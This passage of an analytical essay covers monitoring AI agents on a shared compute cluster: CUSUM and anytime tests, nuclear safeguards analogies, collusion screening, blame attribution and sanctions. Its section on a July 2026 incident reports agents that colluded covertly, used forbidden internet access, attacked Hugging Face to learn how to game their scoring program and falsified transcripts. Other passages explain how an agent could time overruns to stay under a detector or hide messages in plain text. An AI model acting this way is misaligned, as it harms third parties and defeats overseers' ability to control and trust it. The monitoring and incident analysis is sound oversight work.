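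Wald's test also assumes that the agent behaved in the same way from the first reading. An agent that keeps to the limit for six hours brings the total down to about −30, and if it then starts to overschedule, it has that credit to use up. E. S. Page of Cambridge published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which never lets the total fall below zero:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − 55).

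Here x<sub>t</sub> is the draw in hour t, S<sub>0</sub> is zero, and the alarm sounds when S<sub>t</sub> reaches a threshold h. In the following invented example, h is 50 and the agent raises its draw from 50 to 60 units at the start of hour 4.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 52 | 61 | 47 | 63 | 57 | 69 | 52 | 66 | 59 | 64 | 48 | 68 |
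| Sum | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 24 | 21 | 32 | 36 | 45 | 38 | 51 |

The alarm sounds on the ninth reading after the change, although no single reading reached 70.

The choice of h sets the exchange between delay and false alarms. The figures below use a standard approximation and assume independent draws.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms, one honest agent | False alarms among twenty honest agents | Average delay for an agent that moves to 60 |
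|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 days | 1.4 a day | 8.3 hours |
| 50 | 39 days | one every 2 days | 10.3 hours |
| 60 | 107 days | one every 5 days | 12.3 hours |
| 70 | 292 days | one every 15 days | 14.3 hours |

Allowing two more hours of delay makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, which is worthwhile as long as two hours of overuse does little damage. With h at 50, the CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the sixteen-hour average and responds about six hours sooner. An alarm on single readings would need a threshold of about 81 to give so few false alarms, and would then take 52 hours on average to catch the agent.

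The delays in the table assume that the sum is zero when the overrun starts, which is the worst case for the operator. Statisticians often judge a test by its worst case, following a criterion that Gary Lorden proposed in 1971. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) uses the same kind of starting point to bound the detection delay for a swarm of robots.

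No statistic can eliminate the trade-off between false alarms and delay. *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (2025) gives a lower bound on delay that is proportional to the logarithm of the time between false alarms and inversely proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the readings look before and after the change. On the cluster, the divergence for an overrun of d units is d²/200 per hour, so halving the overrun makes the shortest achievable delay about four times as long.

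The number of false alarms that a given error rate produces also depends on how often the monitor takes a reading. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM to the output of language models to find the point where a model starts making things up. It treats an average of 100 non-hallucinated tokens (words or parts of words) between false alarms as the standard setting, or a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per token. With the same setting, the cluster's hourly meter would produce nearly 5 false alarms a day across twenty honest agents, and a meter that reported every minute would produce 288.

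### Capping the chance of ever accusing an honest agent

A CUSUM that runs long enough will flag every honest agent. The tests in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) instead keep the probability of any false alarm below a chosen level, however long the monitoring goes on.

The method tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets each round that the agent is deviating, at odds that would be fair if it were complying. The operator flags the agent if that wealth reaches a threshold b. If the agent is complying, the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1, so the chance of ever flagging it is at most 1/b. On the cluster, the gambler's wealth would be the same likelihood ratio as in Wald's test. To limit the chance of ever flagging any of twenty honest agents to 5 per cent, the operator would set b at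 20/0.05 = 400. If an agent scheduled 60 from the first hour, the wealth would reach 400 after about thirteen hours, about six hours later than if the operator were watching only that agent.

Gauthier and colleagues also describe a looser version that limits the expected share of false accusations among all accusations. That share is closer to what the companies care about when only 27 per cent of alarms are correct. The looser version helps when several agents deviate at once, but with a single deviator among the twenty, the threshold is still 400.

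In simulated games, detection time varied with the inverse square of the deviation's size, as the theory predicts, so a deviation half as large took about four times as long to find. This held in a pursuit game even when the monitor did not know the size of the deviation in advance. However, the analysis of delay covers agents that deviate steadily. If an agent on the cluster kept to the limit for a week first, the gambler would lose almost everything, and the agent could then overschedule for roughly another week before the evidence returned to its starting level. CUSUM avoids this by discarding the credit for good behaviour, but it continues to raise occasional false alarms for as long as it runs. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the same division in the wider literature, where methods that control the false-alarm rate instead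 of the average time between alarms often respond more slowly.

CUSUM looks like the better default for a regime that expects participants to start honestly and perhaps change later. With CUSUM, however, one alarm can't justify much of a response by itself, and the regime's schedule of responses needs to specify how to treat repeated alarms.

### Figures that nuclear inspectors fix in advance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. It decides beforehand how large a loss matters, how soon it wants to know, and how often it will accept being wrong. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The glossary also estimates the conversion time, the time a state with everything else ready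 would need to turn the material into metal components for a weapon. The timeliness goals in the last column come from the glossary's 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as pure compounds | one month |
| Unirradiated highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | the same | one month |
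| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year |

The 2001 goals applied to states where the agency had not concluded that all nuclear material was declared. The agency could allow more time in other states. The 2022 edition puts more weight on targets set for each state. The one-month goal for separated plutonium was already a compromise, because a state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have finished the components about three weeks before the month ended.

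Detection probability has a price in inspectors' time. The 2001 edition gives 90 per cent as the "high" level and 20 per cent as the "low" one, and the 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50 per cent. To find the number of items to check, the agency uses the formula

n = N(1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>), rounded up,

where N is the number of items, β the acceptable chance of a miss, and D the number of items a diverter would have to empty to obtain the goal amount. Take a store of 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so that D is 4. The inspectors must check 6 containers for a 20 per cent chance of picking at least one empty one, 16 for a 50 per cent chance and 44 for 90 per cent. The real chance of detection is lower if their instruments sometimes fail to recognise a container with material missing. For false alarms, the 2001 edition gives a usual limit of 5 per cent, and the 2022 edition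 gives 1 per cent as an example.

Bulk plants, which handle powder, liquid or gas, also have to account for their material. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the opening stock plus additions minus removals, less the stock that the operator finds at the end of the period. In a plant that handles only countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other value needs an explanation. In a bulk plant, a nonzero MUF is normal because every measurement has an error. Inspectors therefore estimate the standard deviation of MUF and test whether MUF lies within two or three standard deviations of zero.

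The IAEA's expected measurement uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing, which dates from the 1970s, is 1 per cent. For a plant handling 800 kg in a period, one standard deviation is therefore 8 kg, or one significant quantity. With the alarm limit at two standard deviations, a loss of 8 kg would trigger an alarm about 16 per cent of the time, the same probability as for the cluster's hourly alarm at 70. With the limit at three standard deviations, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. Better statistics can't make such a balance detect this loss reliably, and the agency also relies on seals, surveillance and its own measurements.

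When a material balance fails to close, the agency first looks for an innocent cause. It calls an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe, a "discrepancy". If it finds no innocent explanation, it may determine that declared material is unaccountably missing. A significant difference in the material balance is a possible "anomaly", a condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Inspectors also add up material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods and look for a trend, since honest errors should largely cancel out.

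The cluster companies could write similar figures into their agreement. With h at 50, they would accept an average delay of ten hours in detecting an overrun of 10 units, and a false alarm somewhere on the cluster every two days. After that average delay, the deviator would have gained about 100 and the others would have lost about 300, so the delay also affects how large a sanction has to be.

### When readings move together

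All the error rates for the cluster depend on the readings being independent. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which averages out as inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic error, which does not. If the cluster's meter reads 3 units high, averaging sixteen hours of readings reduces the random error but leaves the result 3 units too high. The same bias cuts the average time between CUSUM false alarms for an honest agent from 39 days to a little over four.

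Correlation from one hour to the next also causes more false alarms. A long job that runs over in one hour tends to run over in the next. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.5 and fades steadily after that, the sixteen-hour mean has a standard deviation of 4.1 instead of 2.5. Twenty honest agents then set off the alarm at 55 about 3.4 times a day, five times the planned rate. The operator can estimate the correlation from past data and raise the threshold, but this again lengthens the delay.

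Errors can also affect all the agents at once. A slow disk makes every agent's jobs run long, and the operator gets twenty alarms in one morning after a quiet month. Subtracting the cluster-wide average from each agent's draw removes the shared error but also hides an overrun by all the agents together.

### After a model update

A company may replace the language model behind its agent, and the new model may estimate the length of jobs differently. Suppose the agent still schedules 50 units but its draws now vary with a standard deviation of 15. It will set off the hourly alarm at 70 in 9 per cent of hours without breaking any rule. If all twenty agents run on the same model and change on the same day, the operator gets about 44 false alarms a day instead of 11. An update can also hide deviation. If the new model pads its estimates, so that a schedule of 50 produces an average draw of only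 45, the agent can add 5 units and still average 50.

Nuclear safeguards deal with this through a duty to declare changes. A state must submit an updated description of a plant whenever it plans a modification relevant to safeguards or the plant's design or operating practices change significantly. An unreported change that matters for safeguards is itself a possible anomaly. The cluster agreement could likewise require notice of a new model, followed by a period in which the operator measures the agent's new average. The period can't be very short, because any error in that estimate would act as a permanent overrun or a permanent allowance in the test. After 16 hours the estimate still has a standard error of 2.5 units, and reducing that to 1 unit takes 100 hours.

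Another approach is to adjust the threshold to recent behaviour. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports that an adaptive method detected an agent drifting from its goal in 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. The false positive rate was below 1 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent. These results call for some caution because the paper also says the adaptive method was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster across types of anomaly, while its averages give a difference of 6.7 seconds.

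*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes adjusting a CUSUM detector's threshold after every reading so that alarms settle at a chosen long-run frequency. The printed update rule seems to have its sign reversed. It raises the threshold after each reading without an alarm and lowers it after each alarm, whereas keeping the frequency steady requires the opposite.

Even with the sign corrected, an adaptive threshold has a serious weakness. The monitor can't distinguish false alarms from real ones, so it holds the frequency of all alarms steady. An agent that overschedules every hour would push its own threshold up until its alarms were as rare as an honest agent's. It would be safer to set the threshold from a declared measuring period and keep it fixed until the next declared change.

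### Participants who know the test

The IAEA's glossary names two ways a diverter might exploit the statistics. In protracted diversion, the diverter takes many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the period. In diversion into MUF, it removes material, adjusts the books to match, and relies on measurement uncertainty to cover the gap.

Both have close equivalents on the cluster. Against a CUSUM with h at 50, an agent that schedules 60 takes an average of about 100 extra units before the alarm. Smaller excesses take more in total, because an agent that schedules 55 lasts 38 hours and takes 190, while one that schedules 52 lasts more than eight days and takes nearly 400. An agent that can read its own meter could do better by calculating the sum, overscheduling while the sum is low and returning to 50 as it nears the threshold. Gauthier and colleagues leave open how learning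 agents would respond to detection, and the error rates of all these tests are little guide to how they would perform against an agent that adapts to them in this way.

The operator can run a second, slower CUSUM to detect small overruns. If it subtracts 51 from each reading instead of 55 and sounds the alarm at 145, it gives false alarms about as often as the first and finds an agent scheduling 52 in about four and a half days on average. Running both roughly doubles the false alarms, and the agent's overruns still total more than 200 units before detection.

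Random inspection is harder to plan around. At some nuclear plants, operators declare their activities to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors may arrive at short notice to check the declarations against what is there. On the cluster, each company could commit to a record of its schedule every hour, and the operator could pick one hour in fifty at random and examine the scheduling software's own files. An agent at 52 units would then go undetected for 50 hours on average, less than half as long as with the slower CUSUM, provided that the companies accept the inspections and the files are genuine.

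## Deviation by groups, and finding who is responsible

The hourly meter and the random inspections test one agent at a time. Every agent in a group can pass these tests while the group still defeats the purpose of the agreement, because the evidence is in how their actions combine.

Suppose the operator auctions a block of spare capacity each week and four of the agents bid for it. Over twelve weeks, each of the four wins three times, which is what fair competition would produce on average. But the wins come in strict rotation (A, B, C, D, then A again). If every bidder had an equal and independent chance each week, a strict rotation in some order would occur in about one in 700,000 twelve-week periods (4!/4<sup>12</sup>). The operator can see the rotation only by comparing the four agents' records.

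The rotation is strong evidence that the agents did not have equal and independent chances of winning, but it does not prove an agreement. An agent that has just won a block may bid low until it has used the block up, and four agents doing that would take turns without any coordination. The losing bids help to separate the two explanations, because an agent that bids low while it has a long backlog of jobs probably isn't trying to win.

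### Reading the evidence at group level

Parties can collude tacitly, by watching and matching one another's moves without communicating. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not exchange messages. Sellers are normally allowed to set high prices, so a monitor that checked each program separately would find no violation. Regulators of electricity markets therefore look for patterns across sellers, such as prices that bunch unusually closely or several producers holding back capacity at once.

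Group-level evidence can also reveal overruns that are too small to find in any one agent. Suppose all twenty agents on the cluster schedule 52 units. With the CUSUM threshold at 50, each agent would take more than eight days on average to set off its alarm. But the cluster's total draw would rise by 40 units, against a standard deviation of about 45, because the agents' overruns add up while their random errors partly cancel. A CUSUM on the total that subtracts 1,020 from each hour's reading and has a threshold of 245 would sound after about 12 hours on average, with a false alarm only once in 39 days. Individual alarms would also become more frequent, at roughly one every ten hours across the cluster instead of one every two days, but they would keep coming from different agents.

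A slow disk would also raise the total, and subtracting the cluster-wide average would hide both the disk's effect and the overrun. The operator can instead run a test job of known length every hour. If the test job also slows down, the disk is the more likely cause.

Idowu and colleagues describe the problem as distinguishing coordination from correlation. Agents that run on the same model or learned from the same data may make the same choice at the same time without any contact. A monitor therefore needs a baseline for how independent agents would behave, and nobody has one yet for new kinds of market.

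Collusion by a few participants is harder to find because the honest majority dilutes it in market-wide figures. Wallimann and colleagues (2023), whose work Idowu and colleagues summarise, dealt with this in procurement by computing their statistics for subgroups of bidders. But the number of subgroups grows quickly. Twenty agents form 4,845 possible groups of four, so a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 48 groups even if none had colluded. These screens were also built on records of human cartels, so they may not work as well on AI agents. Reading the messages of language-model agents does not reliably reveal collusion either, because experiments have shown that such agents can hide information in ordinary-looking text.

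### Measures borrowed from cartel enforcement

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that governments and buyers use against collusion into five groups and propose a counterpart for AI agents in each.

| Measure | Example among companies | Counterpart for AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | penalties in training, loss of tools or channels, exclusion | showing which agent or training choice produced the collusion |
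| Leniency | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | immunity for the first agent to report | an agent may not represent its conduct as collusion at all |
| Monitoring and auditing | statistical screens of bids and prices | logs of messages, actions and memory, with some random audits | independent agents can look coordinated |
| Market design | container lines had to stop announcing future price intentions | sealed bids, delayed feedback, a mix of models | the same restrictions hinder useful cooperation |
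| Governance | bidders certify that they have not consulted rivals | separating those who tune agents from those who set alarm thresholds | millions of interactions a day are too many for people to review |

The measures can undermine one another. Detailed public records help a cartel watch its own members for cheating. If the cluster companies witness one another's job logs, as in the peer-auditing scheme of Haeberlen and colleagues, they also learn at once when a partner in a bid rotation has broken the agreement. The operator can reduce this problem by keeping bids private and publishing only totals, after a delay.

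A penalty measured against a group's average may also miss collusion by the whole group. Idowu and colleagues report a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs paid a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. But if all the programs already charged the same high price, none would be above the average, so none would pay. The penalty presumably works by making it costly to raise prices first while the programs are still learning, so it would be a weak remedy for an existing cartel.

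### Leniency for those who confess

Leniency gives each member of a group a reason to betray the others before they betray it. Suppose each of the four bidders gains 10 from the rotation, the sanction is 100 each, and the operator has a 5 per cent chance of catching them unaided. The expected sanction is 5, so the rotation pays. Now let the first agent to confess go free and keep nothing. If an agent stays silent and believes there is a chance q that one of the others will confess, it can expect

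10 − 100 × (0.05 + 0.95q).

This is negative once q exceeds about 5 per cent. With three partners, less than 2 per cent distrust of each is enough to make confessing the better choice. However, the calculation covers only a single decision. An agent that expects years of profit from the rotation, or retaliation from the others if it confesses, has more reason to stay silent.

It also assumes that the agent knows it is colluding, but a program that learned to charge high prices by trial and error may have nothing to confess. A proposal by Banerjee (2023), described by Idowu and colleagues, avoids this problem by responding to prices instead of confessions. The platform promises to top up the revenue of the first agent that cuts its price, but only if the others then cut theirs to punish it. Each agent therefore has an incentive to cut first, and needs to learn only that a price cut is safe.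 If prices fall to the competitive level straight away, the platform pays nothing.

Agents could exploit generous rewards by taking turns to collude and confess. They could also make false reports. On the cluster, the operator would do better to offer leniency to the companies, because their staff can recognise a collusive arrangement and produce records of it.

Not all coordination deserves a sanction. The cluster agreement resembles a cartel that restricts output, since twenty companies agree to limit their use. But the limit of 50 units spares every participant the delays of an overloaded cluster, whereas the bid rotation takes money from the operator. Two agents that agree to run their heavy jobs at different times of day coordinate as closely as the four bidders, and everyone benefits. The agreement should therefore list the kinds of coordination it forbids, since a general ban on unusual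 correlation would also discourage useful arrangements like this.

### Naming the responsible agent

Attribution means establishing which participant is responsible for a deviation. Even when all the agents are honest and the full record is available, current methods often get it wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. If a regime used the best agent-identification method to impose sanctions, almost half would fall on the wrong agent.

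Later methods are better at finding the step where a task went wrong. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model propose a correction to a suspect step and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method found the right step in about 47 per cent of cases from automatically generated systems and 29 per cent from hand-built ones, compared with 17 and 12 per cent for its baseline. The strongest current models may do better, but the benchmark contains ordinary mistakes, whereas an agent that expects a sanction has a reason to leave a misleading record.

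Group deviations pose a further problem because there may be no decisive step. Suppose the cluster's queue fails when overruns reach 30 units in total, and four agents each overschedule by 10. Correcting any one of them leaves 30, so the queue would still have failed. If an agent is responsible only when the harm would not have happened without its deviation, then none of the four is responsible.

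*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* uses a rule based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Imagine the agents arriving one after another in a random order. An agent's responsibility is the average, over all possible orders, of

φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S),

where S is the set of agents that arrived before agent i, and φ is 1 if the harm occurs with only those agents present and 0 otherwise. In the example, the third arrival always tips the queue over. Each agent is third in a quarter of the orders, so each bears a quarter of the responsibility. If one agent had overscheduled by 30 and another by 10, the first would bear all of it.

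In simulations where 10 per cent of the agents were adversarial, the method's top-ranked suspect was correct 97 per cent of the time on average. Under such attacks, the median delay before detection was 71 simulated steps, with half of all delays between 39 and 177. The agents were reinforcement-learning programs on simple shared tasks, so the result is weak evidence about language-model agents. The method infers influence when one agent's past conduct helps to predict another's, so an agent that merely reacts first to news that everyone receives will look like the cause of what the others do. Across all its settings, the whole framework, including its corrective measures, reduced the share of compromised interactions by a median of 11.9 per cent, a modest reduction given how accurately it identified suspects.

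### Why cheap new identities undo sanctions

Identifying the guilty agent is of little use if it can return under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, analyses this problem in online communities where anyone can register again for free. Members can escape a bad reputation by changing names, so the others have to treat every newcomer with suspicion. All newcomers, including honest ones, must then accept a period of worse treatment before they earn full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick showed that, as long as names are free, no other arrangement can sustain substantially more cooperation.

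On the cluster, an agent that schedules 60 units gains about 100 units before the CUSUM detects it. If the operator excludes the agent and a new registration costs less than that gain is worth, the company can repeat this indefinitely, because each new name starts with a CUSUM total of zero. The operator could limit newcomers to 40 units an hour. Ten hours at that limit would roughly cancel the gain. Twenty would make the plan unprofitable, but every honest newcomer would also lose 200 units of work. A refundable deposit costs honest participants less, provided they can afford to tie up the money.

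Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once. A trusted body checks who the applicant is, and cryptography can prevent that body from linking the applicant to the name they later use. For AI agents, the harder question is what the identifier should refer to. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a sanctioned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" whose parameters differ by 1 per cent, and that nobody has settled when a modified agent becomes a new one.

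The cluster can mostly avoid that question by attaching the identifier to the company and listing its agents and models underneath. A sanction then still applies if the company changes models. A persistent identifier would also let the operator add up an owner's overruns across several agents and know whom to contact about a malfunction. It would not stop a company from acting through a subsidiary, so the registration check has to cover who controls the applicant.

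Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating agents' names so that colluders can't recognise one another. This is compatible with their call for stable identities if the operator regularly changes the names that agents show each other but keeps a permanent record of who they are.

### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

The largest known group deviation by AI agents took place inside OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can find and exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another through an internal server that supplied software packages, and used it as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between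 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents wanted to deceive the program that scored them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in and a few refused. Many of those that joined had reasoned that the attack was outside their task.

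People and monitoring tools at both companies noticed parts of this as it developed.

| Date | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access, during training | the leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | a security tool flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
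| 5 July | an alert about an outage led responders to a compromised package server | OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face's own monitoring flagged an intrusion | Hugging Face contained it, disclosed it and told law enforcement |
| 19 July | a security tool flagged unusual use of OpenAI's internal credentials | OpenAI began to stop the tests |

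Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized these missed signals. The June responders had already identified both the test and the message board, so detection worked. The failures came later, in judging how serious the finding was and in communicating it to the people who handled the next alert. Responders fixed the particular fault behind each alert but did not examine the wider pattern.

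Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which language models pick out real signals from security data. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours instead of the usual days. It established that an autonomous system was responsible, but could not determine which model was involved or whose it was.

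Identifying the agents' owner required evidence from both companies. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack, and its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Bulling and colleagues proved that monitors can be insufficient separately but sufficient together, and this is a practical example. The match came nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after the disclosure. A registry of agent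 identifiers would have helped only if the agents had presented their identifiers, and these agents were using other people's credentials.

Responsibility within the group is harder to divide. One coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments that originated with it. Other agents took over as main coordinators during the attack itself, so removing the first one might have changed little. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined. The cases METR found were small tests. Its AI classifier missed some cases that the investigators later noticed, so the true share is probably higher. METR's three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. OpenAI set the period they could examine.

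These distinctions hardly affected the response. Most of the attack came from copies of one experimental model, so singling out individual copies would have left the cause in place. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, although it found one more version still running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. The shutdown included the copies that had refused to take part, which would be unfair as a punishment but is reasonable as a way to contain harm. The company is responsible for the harm, since it had several warnings and kept the tests going.

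The pauses then extended to models that had played no part in the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The incident was not the only reason for the tighter safeguards, which OpenAI attributes partly to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model.

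When one of the most severe alerts reaches responders, OpenAI now also expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If the June alert had received the highest rating under this rule, the on-call staff would have needed evidence that the test was safe to continue. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in. But the company improved that monitor by studying this incident, so the figure is weak evidence of how soon the monitor would detect a group that behaves differently.

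## How certain and how large a sanction must be to deter

Once the operator knows which company's agent overscheduled, it can impose a sanction. To deter, the sanction has to make overscheduling a losing choice, so its size depends on how often the operator catches it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper to *Institutional AI* that tests its approach on agents colluding in a market, use the condition

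pS ≥ g.

Here p is the probability that a deviation leads to a sanction, S is the loss from the sanction (including profit lost during a suspension), and g is the gain from deviating. The gain is measured per round of the market, but the probability is measured over a monitoring window. If that window covers several rounds, g has to include the gain from all of them.

The condition also ignores mistakes. Suppose the monitor sanctions an honest participant with probability a. A deviator then expects g − pS and an honest participant expects −aS, so honesty is at least as good when

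(p − a)S ≥ g.

False positives weaken deterrence because they take away part of the advantage of behaving well. If the monitor sanctions honest and dishonest agents equally often, no sanction deters, however large. At the smallest sanction that does deter, an honest participant expects to lose

aS = g/(p/a − 1).

For a given gain, this loss depends only on the ratio of p to a. An agent that schedules 60 sets off the hourly alarm at 70 about seven times as often as an honest agent does, so an honest agent loses 10/6, or about 1.7, an hour.

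The table applies the condition to several alarms, assuming that every alarm leads to the same fine.

| Alarm | Overrun to deter | Smallest fine that deters | Honest agent's loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly reading above 70 | 10 units in one hour | 74 | 1.7 |
| Hourly reading above 80 | 10 units in one hour | 467 | 0.6 |
| Hourly reading above 90 | 10 units in one hour | about 7,600 | 0.2 |
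| Sixteen-hour mean above 55 | 10 units in all sixteen hours | 168 | 0.2 |
| Sixteen-hour mean above 55 | 10 units in one hour of the sixteen | 578 | 0.8 |

Even 1.7 an hour is small compared with the 20 that each company saves when everyone keeps to the limit. The sixteen-hour average looks much better, but a fine of 168 deters only constant overuse. An agent facing that fine would gain most by overscheduling in four hours out of sixteen, ending about 17 ahead of an honest agent. The operator has to raise the fine to 578 to make short overruns unprofitable.

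The operator can keep mistaken fines from being wasted by dividing each fine among the other nineteen companies, so that honest companies get back on average what they pay. Mistaken suspensions can't be offset this way, because the work the suspended agent would have done is lost.

### Certainty against severity

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which founded the modern economics of law enforcement, assumes that potential offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. If only the product pS of the probability and size of the sanction matters, a one in ten chance of losing 100 deters as well as a one in a hundred chance of losing 1,000. Because catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, an enforcer can save money by checking rarely and fining heavily. Becker also noted that real offenders seem to respond more to certainty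 than to severity, which in his model means they like risk.

The cluster operator can lower p in two ways, which affect honest agents differently. It could ignore half the readings at random, which halves both p and a, so the fine doubles to 147 and an honest agent still loses 1.7 an hour. Or it could raise the threshold to 80, which removes a larger share of the false alarms than of the true ones and cuts the honest agent's loss to 0.6. If the readings were normally distributed and the fine had no upper limit, the operator could bring that loss as close to zero as it liked by raising the threshold further.

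*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) examines random audits in a simulation of 120,000 applicants, half of them unqualified. Many combinations of audit rate and penalty deter the same cheats. A firm that counts only its own profit tends to choose the largest penalty, but welfare is highest at a moderate one because it also includes the harm to honest applicants who are wrongly accused. Once the expected penalty is high enough to deter every cheat, raising it further only drives honest applicants away. The moderate optimum depends on the assumption that the harm from a false accusation grows with the square of the penalty. That seems reasonable for a small company that one wrong fine could bankrupt, but less so for a large one.

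The firmest limit on the size of a sanction is what the company has at stake. Suppose a company has paid a deposit of 300 and could move to another cluster at no cost. Then p − a must be at least 10/300, or 3.3 per cent, for a sanction to deter it. An alarm threshold of 70 gives 13.6 per cent, but a threshold of 80 gives only 2.1 per cent, so no fine the operator could collect would deter the company at the higher threshold. A company that has no other cluster to move to has more to lose. If its 50 units of work are worth 50 an hour in total, a sanction of 467 equals about nine hours of exclusion, and one of 7,600 equals more than six days.

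Courts may cap the sanction at a lower level. *The Institutional Window* (2026) considers contracts between companies where the law caps a penalty at a multiple of the loss. To deter, the penalty must equal the loss divided by the probability of proving fault. If the cap is three times the loss, that probability must be at least one in three, and a company that can't reach it has to invest in better evidence or use another kind of sanction. On the cluster, an hour's overrun costs the others 30. A fine of 74 is about two and a half times that loss, but a fine of 467 is nearly sixteen times, and a court might well refuse to enforce it. Using the maximum sanction for small overruns would also leave no heavier sanction for large ones.

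### Punishment when nobody cheated

So far the fine has fallen on one identified agent. When the evidence shows only that somebody may have deviated, the participants can still deter deviation by punishing everyone. Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models a cartel whose firms can't see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces or when demand is weak. The firms agree to compete fiercely for a fixed period whenever the price drops below a trigger level. This threat deters every member from overproducing, so each price war follows weak demand, and the members know it. They still have to carry out the price war, because if the cartel excused low prices, its members would have a reason to overproduce.

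Suppose the cluster had no individual meters, only a reading of total demand. The companies agree that when the total exceeds 1,134 units, three standard deviations above 1,000, everyone will schedule 60 for a set time. Even if all the agents are honest, total demand will cross that line by chance about once a month. One agent's extra 10 units only doubles the probability of crossing it, so the punishment has to be very long to outweigh the gain, about 29 days if the companies are patient. The cluster would spend almost half its time in punishment even if nobody cheated, and each company would lose an average of 9.7 an hour. That is less than the 20 it would lose with no agreement, but far more than the 1.7 it loses with individual meters and fines.

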